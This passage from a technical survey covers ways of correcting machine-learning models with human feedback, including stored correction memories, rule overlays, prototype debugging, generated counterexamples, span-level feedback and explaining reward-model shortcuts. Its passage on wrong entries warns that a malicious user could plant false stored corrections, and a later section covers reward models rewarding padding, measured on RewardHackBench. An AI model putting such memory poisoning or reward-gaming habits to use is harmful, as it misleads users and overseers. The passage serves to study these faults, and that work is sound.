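The memory beat one epoch of fine-tuning on all three datasets. Steinmann and colleagues describe it as on par with longer fine-tuning except on the coloured digits, but longer fine-tuning also leads by more than five points in class accuracy on the birds.

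The reported concept accuracy on the bird pictures is higher with the memory, 98.7% against 96.2%, but the 98.7% is hard to explain. The program reused corrections on about 289 of roughly 6,000 pictures and raised concept accuracy on them from 86.4% to 99.0%, which could lift the overall figure from 94.7% to only about 95.3%. The class accuracies are consistent with each other. On those 289 pictures, class accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%, which is about 240 more correct answers, or four percentage points overall.

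The coloured digits most resemble the wolf-on-snow problem, and on them the memory recovered only about a third of what fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on digits with uninformative colours can reduce the network's reliance on colour everywhere, whereas the memory leaves that reliance in place and corrects only digits that are close to a stored mistake. With the missing 9s, longer fine-tuning barely helped, but a stored 9 could help correct other 9s that looked like it.

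The effect of the number of corrections also differed between datasets. A quarter of the corrections was enough to give an improvement on the digits, while accuracy on the birds rose roughly in proportion to the size of the memory, as one would expect if each correction mostly helped altered copies of its own picture. On ordinary digits, the model was already 97.7% accurate, and its few remaining mistakes were so unlike each other that the program reused no corrections.

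None of this shows which approach overfits less with ten corrections, since both used far more. The memory's clearest advantage is that it needs no training between corrections.

The same store can help decide which pictures a person should check. The program flags a new picture if it lies close to several known mistakes. On the coloured digits, this separated mistakes from right answers with a score of 83.4, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Flagging the cases where the model was least confident scored 65.7, probably because a model is often confident where it uses a shortcut. On birds with a coloured patch in the corner, the store scored 85.1 and low confidence scored 77.4. But the program needed some examples without the shortcut to find those mistakes. The two methods did about equally well on birds without the patch and on the digits with few 9s. On ordinary digits, the store scored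 only 64.6, compared with 93.3 for low confidence.

### Rules that change the input

Edited rules don't require choosing a distance measure, because a rule already defines the cases it covers. FROTE turns such rules into training data. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes an "overlay" that changes the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged.

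Suppose a bank's model approves loans, and its explanation is the rule "age above 30, income above 50,000 and a master's degree". The bank lowers the minimum age, and a user changes the 30 to 26. A 28-year-old with the right income and degree then applies, and the model rejects the application. Because the applicant satisfies the edited rule but not the old one, the program changes the age to 31 in a copy of the application and runs the model again. If the model approves the copy, the program returns the approval with the edited rule and the change it made.

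In general, if $e$ is the old condition and $e'$ the edited one, the program looks for a change $t$ to the input such that

$$e'(x) = 1 \iff e(t(x)) = 1.$$

An applicant meets the new condition exactly when the altered application meets the old one. If the user had raised the age threshold from 26 to 30 instead, the program would have changed an applicant's age from 28 to 25.

Running the model again keeps everything else it has learned. If the model would refuse a 31-year-old with heavy debts, it will also refuse the 28-year-old with the same debts. Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. Under a hard constraint, which might suit a legal requirement, the program returns the user's label whatever the model predicts.

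The soft version works only if the model changes its answer at the boundary of the old rule. That rule is an approximation that another program extracts from the model's predictions. If the model actually refuses most people under 35, changing someone's age from 28 to 31 achieves nothing. This happens more often the less closely the rules match the model's behaviour.

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four public datasets using logistic regression. When the model had trained on at least a fifth of the data, soft constraints improved its accuracy between refits, and they usually did better than hard ones. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules decide the outcome and a model adds little.

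Daly and colleagues then trained the model on only 2% of the data, which is about 11 cases in the smallest dataset. A version refitted after every ten new labels soon overtook the soft constraints, and the hard constraints soon overtook that version. With so little training, the model's predictions were less reliable than the rules. They suggest watching for a performance gap between the two kinds of constraint as a sign that the model needs retraining.

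These results are probably optimistic. The simulated user's rules came from the whole dataset, including the test cases, so the corrections already reflected the answers. Daly and colleagues also made sure that no two edited rules conflicted.

### Early feedback memories for language models

A language model can read a stored correction as part of its prompt, so the correction can be an ordinary sentence. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first systems of this kind, built around GPT-3. Along with each answer, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about how it had interpreted the question. If a user asked what sounds like "good", GPT-3 might write that the user wanted a synonym, and the user would reply that they wanted a word with the same sound. The program saved the question and the clarification. When a later question was similar enough, it added the clarification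 to the prompt.

This feedback corrects an explanation, and the user can give it without knowing the right answer. In an experiment with a simulated user, GPT-3 correctly interpreted 37% of questions about word relations without the memory and 98% with it. When the prompt was instead filled with as much recent feedback as would fit, the figure was 80%. On unscrambling words, the two ways of using feedback scored 90% and 91%, compared with 77% without feedback.

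Those tasks suit a memory because they reuse a few standard phrasings. Moral judgements were harder. Filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but the descriptions share hardly any words. Searching with an ordinary measure of sentence similarity raised the score on one such task from 34.4% to only 38.5%. Training a separate model to guess the relevant feedback before searching for it raised the score to 45.2%, so better retrieval accounted for more than half of the total gain.

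The Revision Transformer stores users' answers to moral questions. It comes from the group that compared the six correction methods described earlier. In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) combined it with the language model T0 and used an existing dataset to simulate the feedback.

| Stored answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% |
| 398,468 (all the training data) | 86% |
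| 29,825 (those that helped on validation questions) | 86% |
| 32,912 (adding answers where the search had found nothing) | 91% |

Most of the stored answers were unnecessary. The last 3,087 answers raised accuracy by about five points, roughly twice as much per answer as the first 29,825. This suggests asking people for feedback where the store has gaps. Still, even the smallest useful store here was far larger than one person could write.

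As the researchers tightened the threshold for a match, fewer questions received a stored answer, and accuracy fell back towards 63%. Accuracy was above average on the questions with a very close match. A loose threshold may do less damage here than in CB2M, because a language model can ignore an irrelevant sentence. In one example, the program added a note about aircraft polluting the environment to a question about the fastest way to reach New York, and T0 still recommended flying.

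### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems let the language model write its own notes from the feedback and decide when to search for them. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this with an agent that handles requests from simulated bank customers. The agent could already search about 700 policy documents. After a failed task, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". It attempted each of 97 tasks four times.

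| Model | Average success without memory | Average success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% |

Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Both models did about as well on first attempts with the memory as without it, even though the memory usually already held rules from many other tasks. The rules therefore helped when the same situation came back with the customer's wording changed, but there was little sign that they helped in different situations. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because the tasks have little in common.

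A good rule in the store does not guarantee success either. After Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of these corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. When it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, it repeated its successes 88% of the time but solved half as many tasks. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that a general rule can give the wrong result in a situation that looks similar, but they saw no clear harm to tasks the models could already do.

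Unlike an edit to one model's weights, the stored rules also transferred to a different model. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, and Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules.

The results warrant caution because the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, the feedback contained no errors, and they ran each condition only once. The feedback also gave the right actions for a task, which is more information than marking part of an explanation as wrong.

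*MemoryBench* is a better test of whether feedback carries over, because its test cases differ from the ones that received feedback. Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) built it from 11 datasets of legal, academic and everyday tasks and used a language model to simulate the users. They compared three specialised memory systems with plain retrieval, which stores the feedback conversations and searches them for similar ones. Memory usually helped, but none of the specialised systems consistently beat plain retrieval. On tasks with a short input and a long output, the model did best with no memory. On legal and academic tasks, performance fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated.

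These experiments mainly used a small open model, Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model might make better use of the feedback. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) gives some support for that. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each worked through series of three related tasks and saved notes on simulated feedback. After two rounds of feedback, they did at least as well as when they criticised and revised their own answers, though the study had only 15 examples per model. None of the three studies covers the memory features built into consumer chatbots or feedback from real users.

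### Search, storage and wrong entries

A stored correction takes effect at once, whereas each refit in the earlier example took over eight minutes, but every later prediction requires a search. For pictures, the search needs little memory or computation. Ten thousand encodings of 2,048 numbers each take up about 80 megabytes. Comparing a new picture with all of them takes around 20 million multiplications, while one pass through the network that Steinmann and colleagues used for birds takes several billion.

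Text takes more computation, because a language model has to read a retrieved note each time it uses one. In the MemPrompt experiments, filling the prompt with recent feedback cost about three times as much as retrieving a single clarification. Elaborate memory systems can also be slow to store new entries. In *MemoryBench*, MemoryOS mostly took more than 17 seconds to store each case, and Mem0 could not process the longest inputs in a reasonable time.

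Corrections can also conflict. One user may want "similar" to mean a synonym while another wants a rhyme, and the nearest stored question does not show which of them is asking. Giving each user a separate memory resolves conflicting preferences, but it does not help when two experts disagree about the same X-ray, and CB2M would apply whichever correction was nearer.

A malicious user can do more damage with a false stored correction than with a false label, because the correction takes effect immediately and can target a particular kind of case. Madaan et al., Friedrich et al. and Steinmann et al. all warn about this, but their experiments include only honest feedback. Stored feedback may also reveal personal information about the people who gave it.

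An advantage of storing corrections this way is that people can read and delete them. When a user removes a correction from CB2M, the affected pictures go back to their earlier predictions, unless another stored mistake is close enough for its correction to apply instead. After fine-tuning on ten corrections, removing one means restoring the old weights and retraining on the other nine. Some newer memories lose part of this advantage. The system that Tablan and colleagues tested merges notes that repeat each other and derives new notes from groups of old ones, so a deleted correction may survive in a note that someone else relies on.

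The same trade-off appears in methods that put the memory inside the network. *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) describes an editor that stores one layer's activations and retrieves them for similar inputs. It can make thousands of edits in a row without affecting how the model handles unrelated inputs, but a list of activations is much harder for a person to check than a sentence.

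The original fault stays in the model, whatever form the memory takes. A wolf classifier with a hundred stored corrections still relies on snow whenever a photograph is too far from all of them. Madaan and colleagues therefore see a memory as a way to avoid repeating mistakes between rounds of retraining, which might be a week or several months apart, and to collect feedback for the next round. For image models, collecting that feedback means keeping the corrected pictures as well as their encodings. Retraining changes how the network encodes every picture, so distances to the old encodings become meaningless, and the program has to encode the stored pictures again and choose a new threshold.

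## Getting more training signal from each correction

A network is less likely to overfit to a handful of corrections if each one applies to many cases. With 500 cases per correction, ten corrections would give the network 5,000 cases to fit, so memorising a few pictures would no longer be enough. But the cases have to differ from each other. In the clothing test described earlier, raising the number of CAIPI's randomised copies from three to five per picture improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

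Using one judgement to produce many training examples also repeats any mistake in it. Suppose people get one judgement in ten wrong. Among 5,000 separate judgements, about 500 would be wrong, but the mistakes would differ and training could largely average them out. If ten judgements each produce 500 training examples, there is a 65% chance that at least one judgement is wrong, and each wrong one produces 500 examples with the same mistake.

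### Judgements that cover more than one picture

ProtoPDebug applies a person's judgement about one visual part to the many photographs in which a network recognises that part. It works with part-prototype networks, which store a few typical patches of training photographs, called prototypes, for each class. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely the photograph's patches resemble each prototype and adds up the similarities. One prototype for wolves might be a muzzle and another a patch of snow. A person looks at each prototype next to the training photographs that match it best, and rejects the snow with one click.

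The program saves the rejected snow patch and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on any wolf prototype that resembles it. If the program only deleted the snow prototype, another prototype could come to match snow in later training. With the penalty, one click affects every photograph with snow, and nobody has to outline the snow in each one.

How a correction spreads depends on how the network measures similarity. If the network represents snow and white fur similarly, rejecting the snow also penalises a prototype for fur. There can also be many prototypes to check, for example 2,000 in a network with ten for each of 200 classes. People do seem to find it fairly easy to judge whether an image patch is spurious. Enouen and Galhotra's students agreed much more about which image patches were spurious than about which text concepts were.

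Most image classifiers have no prototypes, so people have to mark regions of individual pictures. In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared marking what a network should ignore with marking what it should use. They trained small networks on 60,000 pictures of clothing with a 4×4 patch added to each. The patch was in a random corner in one version of the data and in a fixed place for each class in the other. A simulated user marked either the patch or the garment in every picture, and the training loss compared these masks with GradCAM heat maps. The overlap scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

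| Position of patch | Feedback | Overlap of heat map with garment | Overlap with patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corner | none | 0.27 | 0.05 | 87.7% |
| | use the garment | 0.44 | 0.03 | 85.2% |
| | ignore the patch | 0.65 | 0.02 | 85.5% |
| Fixed for each class | none | 0.21 | 0.04 | 88.0% |
| | use the garment | 0.44 | 0.03 | 84.5% |
| | ignore the patch | 0.70 | 0.04 | 86.2% |

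Marking the patch moved the heat maps onto the garment more than marking the garment did, and it lowered accuracy less. A patch of 16 pixels is also quicker to mark than a whole garment. But the experiment is weak evidence about removing a shortcut, because the uncorrected networks hardly relied on one. Their heat maps barely touched the patch, and they were already about 88% accurate, compared with 58% for the uncorrected network in Friedrich and colleagues' clothing test.

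The same researchers later tried to replace thousands of masks with two examples. In Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023), in *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, the user picks one good explanation and one bad one from the whole collection. Each exemplar is a picture multiplied by its heat map, which darkens everything the heat map leaves out. For every training picture, the loss then includes

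$$\max(d_{\text{good}} - d_{\text{bad}} + 1,\; 0),$$

where $d_{\text{good}}$ and $d_{\text{bad}}$ are the pixel-by-pixel distances from the picture, darkened in the same way, to the two exemplars. With distances of 5.0 and 5.4 the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the picture is closer to the good exemplar by at least 1.

The test used 3,200 chest X-rays in four classes. After training with the exemplars, the heat maps covered 70.5% of the area radiologists marked as relevant, up from 68.5%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 91.0%. On the Covid X-rays, the score fell from 92.5% to 85.5%. Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original network may have used cues such as text and timestamps on the images, or that the exemplars may have been poorly chosen. They did not try other exemplars, so it is hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

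The exemplars may mislead the model, because a single X-ray also records one patient's build and position, and a pixel-by-pixel distance treats those as features to match. The loss pulls all 3,200 pictures towards that one patient. This problem could be worse for photographs of wolves, which can be anywhere in the frame, than for X-rays, which show the lungs in roughly the same place each time. The method has also not yet been shown to save human effort, because a program chose the exemplars using the radiologists' existing masks. A person would have to look through many heat maps to find two good candidates.

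### Pictures that expose the classifier's mistakes

Another way to get more from a judgement is to ask about a picture made for the purpose. The method in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* works as follows:

1. An image generator alters a training photograph just enough to change the classifier's answer. To turn "not blond" into "blond", for instance, it might add make-up to a portrait and leave the hair dark.
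2. A teacher compares the portrait with the altered copy and decides whether the hair has really become blond.
3. If the hair is still dark, the program adds the copy to the training data with the label "not blond".
4. The program retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

CAIPI relies on the user to mark what is irrelevant. Here the generator finds the feature that the classifier responds to, so the teacher only has to recognise blond hair and need not suspect that the classifier is using make-up. Each judgement still produces at most one training picture, so many judgements are needed, but the current classifier gets each of these pictures wrong. If each copy took three seconds to judge, one round with 1,000 photographs would take 50 minutes.

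The table gives average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class and spurious feature. The comparison includes deep feature reweighting, which fits a new last layer, and RR-ClArC, which penalises gradients inside the network. The first four datasets each had 1,000 pictures and a strong spurious correlation.

| Task | Spurious feature | Original | New last layer | RR-ClArC | Generated pictures |
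|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | copyright tag | 51.3% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital | 55.3% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | size | 65.9% | 73.3% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Generated pictures gave the best result on four of the five tasks. They also helped when the spurious feature matched the class in every training picture, a case where last-layer retraining has no contrary examples. The gain on the cancer task was smaller with a large, frozen pretrained tissue model, from 70.6% to 75.2%.

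All the results in the table come from the oracle, the simulated teacher. The researchers say their method was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect labels for the four groups. But the oracle had learned from exactly the kind of data the classifier lacked, so the comparison may favour the generated pictures.

One experiment did include a human teacher, using the squares with a weaker correlation and a single round of corrections. The oracle improved the classifier most, but the human and a program that checked the changes against masks also improved it. A teacher that accepted and rejected copies at random reduced the classifier to guessing, so the benefit came from the judgements and not just from the extra pictures. The human result is encouraging, but judging the brightness of a square is far easier than judging a tissue sample. The experiment also doesn't show how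 much harm occasional mistakes do. A single mistake affects only one picture, so it should matter less than a consistent misunderstanding of the task.

The choice of generator matters as much as the choice of teacher. The researchers tried four generators on three of the tasks, and only their own improved accuracy on all three. One of the others lowered accuracy on the cancer task from 55.3% to 48.4%.

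The teacher's answers can also help decide when to stop. In each round, the program alters validation pictures and counts how often the true class changes along with the classifier's answer. This avoids relying on ordinary validation data, which contain the same shortcut, but it requires more judgements from the teacher.

### Training pairs from marked phrases

People who give feedback on a language model usually read two answers and choose the better one. This takes several minutes when the answers are long, and it yields one training pair that does not show why the chosen answer was better. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people also mark phrases they like or dislike and tick reasons such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong". These marks correct the answer rather than an explanation of it, but they are as specific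 as a mask over the snow in an image.

The language model then rewrites the disliked phrases one at a time, from left to right, so an answer with three disliked phrases produces three revisions. Each revision and the version before it form a training pair, with the revision as the preferred answer. The 277 marked answers averaged 4.7 disliked phrases each, which gave 1,303 pairs. People took 419 seconds on average to compare two answers, and 455 seconds to compare and mark them, only 9% longer.

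CH-Wang and colleagues used the pairs to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results by Elo score, the rating system used in chess.

| Training pairs | Number | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Better and worse of two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first revision | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final revision | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
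| Successive revisions, a sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Successive revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The model trained on all the revisions scored 169 points higher with human judges than the one trained on ordinary preferences, which on the usual Elo scale means it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. The human judges made only 263 comparisons across all the models, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. With the automatic judge, the gap was larger and much less uncertain.

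Having more pairs explains little of the improvement. Using 1,303 pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points, and a single pair per answer, the original and the final revision, did nearly as well. Neither difference is statistically significant. The improvement seems to come mainly from having a much better answer to learn from. It's unclear how much the human marks contributed, because the researchers did not test revisions the model made without them.

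Splitting the revisions may still limit the damage from a bad one. If the model introduces a factual error in its second revision, the error stays in all the later versions. Only one pair rewards the error, though, because both answers in each later pair contain it. Training on just the original and the final revision rewards the error along with all the good changes.

Near-identical pairs can also be hard to train on. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It sometimes ruined the model when the pairs were successive revisions, so the researchers used validation data to choose a more stable variant. Their annotators also rarely marked the same phrases, so a model trained on one person's marks may partly learn that person's preferences.

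### Explaining and correcting a reward model

Language model training often relies on a *reward model*, which scores answers by predicted human preference. Reward models use shortcuts too, such as giving higher scores to longer answers. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe these shortcuts. Given a question and two answers, the language model writes short reasons why the reward model scored them differently, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

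To test a reason, another language model adds the bullet points to the lower-scoring answer and removes them from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reason passes if adding them raises the score and removing them lowers it. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer reasons that passed over those that failed. The explainer first learned from 4,825 examples written by GPT-4o, and the tests used a further 4,000 pairs of answers. This stage needs no human feedback because the feedback comes entirely from the reward model's scores.

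With one reward model, the share of reasons that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48%. Across all nine combinations of reward model and explainer, the final share was between 38% and 48%. Someone who corrected untested reasons would therefore often be correcting a behavior that the reward model did not have.

When a reason passes, the same judgement can be applied to hundreds of examples. He and colleagues examined 50 pairs of answers for each reward model and kept the passing reasons from pairs where the model disagreed with human preferences. They identified six habits in one model from these reasons, including rewarding padding and repetition of the user's question. GPT-4o then rewrote rejected answers so that each had a feature rewarded by one of the habits but remained worse than the preferred answer. After checks, 528 to 811 pairs remained per reward model. The researchers mixed these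 with an equal number of ordinary pairs to train low-rank adapters. As a control, they trained on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
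| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The rewritten pairs helped in every case, although ordinary pairs alone produced more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The effect on Skywork, initially the strongest model, was very small.

A doubtful judgement about which habits to correct could spread through training. A language model, not a person, chose the six habits. One is giving higher scores to answers that state a precise range of uncertainty, even though stating one is often good practice. In every rewritten pair, only the rejected answer has the feature that the habit rewards, so the reward model can get all these pairs right by penalising that feature. It might then learn to mark down honest statements of uncertainty. The ordinary pairs reduce this risk but don't remove it.

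### Choosing which ties to train on

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies training on *ties*, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature. For example, a program can make a tie by removing the emojis from an answer and pairing the two versions. During training, each version is equally likely to count as the winner, so the model does best by scoring them the same rather than penalising a harmless feature. Once someone has decided that emojis are irrelevant, every answer that contains them can supply a tie.

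Some ties are much more useful than others. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two versions, the loss averaged over both choices of winner is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\bigr], \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $m = 0$ the slope is zero, so a model that already treats the versions equally learns nothing. At $m = 0.2$ the slope is 0.05, and at $m = 2$ it is 0.38, nearly eight times as steep.

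A tie can even make the model rely more on spurious features. Suppose a model gives 2 points per unit of length and 1 point per emoji, though neither should affect the score. In one tie, the first version has three more emojis but is one unit shorter, so it scores 3 − 2 = 1 point higher. Training can close this gap by lowering the emoji weight to 0.7 and raising the length weight to 2.1, since 3 × 0.7 = 2.1. If answers typically differ much more in length than in emojis, this change makes the model rely more on spurious features overall.

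Moya and colleagues propose two ways of choosing ties. The first estimates each tie's *influence*, or how much training on it would change the model's reliance on spurious features. This can detect harmful ties, but it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The second picks the ties with the largest absolute $m$, which requires only running the model. They prove that the second method is the best on average among those that use only $m$, if the differences between versions follow a certain normal distribution and the total weight on ties is small.

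They tested both on Llama 3.2 1B, using test data in which the spurious correlation was reversed. One task was to recommend the better of two hotels, where irrelevant details such as the building's age had correlated with quality in training. In the other task, the safer of two answers had usually contained more emojis in training.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score differences |
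|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotels, choosing ties by score difference did about as well as estimating their influence, and on the emojis it did better, so the extra computation needed to estimate influence brought no benefit here. On the hotels, 300 chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. In the main experiments, the program still trained a new model for each update, using all the original comparisons plus the chosen ties.

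Programs made all the ties in these controlled tasks, but real answers are harder to alter without changing their quality. Shortening an answer may remove something useful, so that the two versions are no longer equally good. If the model correctly gives them very different scores, choosing ties by score difference will favour this false tie. The method could therefore concentrate such mistakes among the ties it chooses, and having a person check those ties before training would be a sensible use of scarce feedback.

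### Helping people find mistakes

Making ties requires someone to know which feature is spurious. A memory of past mistakes can flag new cases that resemble them, but it cannot reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has corrected yet. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) points out that showing people explanations of individual predictions can even hide such mistakes. If a program requests feedback only on cases where the model is uncertain, users don't see the model's confident mistakes and may conclude that it is better than it is.

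Their alternative, explanatory guided learning, shows the user a summary of the whole classifier. The program fits a small decision tree to the classifier's predictions and turns it into rules, usually 5 to 30. In a hepatitis dataset, one rule predicted death for patients aged 39 to 48 whose level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase was above 73. A doctor who doubts the rule can supply a patient for whom it is wrong. The program adds that patient to the training data, refits the classifier and extracts new rules.

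The clearest result comes from artificial data with 100 red points in 25 clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. A program that asked about uncertain cases kept returning to red clusters it had already found. Its F1 score averaged 0.52 over 100 questions but was 0.34 higher on the cases it asked about, so a user judging by those cases would have greatly overestimated it. With the rules as a guide, the average score was 0.70.

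The advantage mostly disappeared on real data. Explanatory guided learning matched or beat all three other ways of choosing examples on 8 of 15 public datasets. Popordanoska and colleagues then planted hidden faults by reversing the labels in ten clusters of each dataset. This should have favoured their method, but it matched or beat all the others on only 7 of the 15.

All the feedback came from a simulated user that picked the rule with the most serious errors about 90% of the time. A less attentive version, which did so 50–80% of the time, produced nearly as good a classifier. But neither version ever gave a wrong label or had to make sense of a list of 30 rules.

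The rules also only approximate the classifier. If a set of rules can differ from the classifier it summarises on up to 10% of cases, a user who corrects every error visible in the rules may still leave the classifier wrong on up to 20%. Half of that comes from the mismatch between the current classifier and its rules, and half from the mismatch between the ideal classifier and the rules that would summarise it. More detailed rules match the classifier more closely but take longer to read.

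In this method, the user judges a rule that covers many cases, but the program learns from only one example at a time. It could learn more by asking the user to correct the rule and then generating examples from the corrected rule, as FROTE does. However, a mistaken correction would then affect every case the rule covers.
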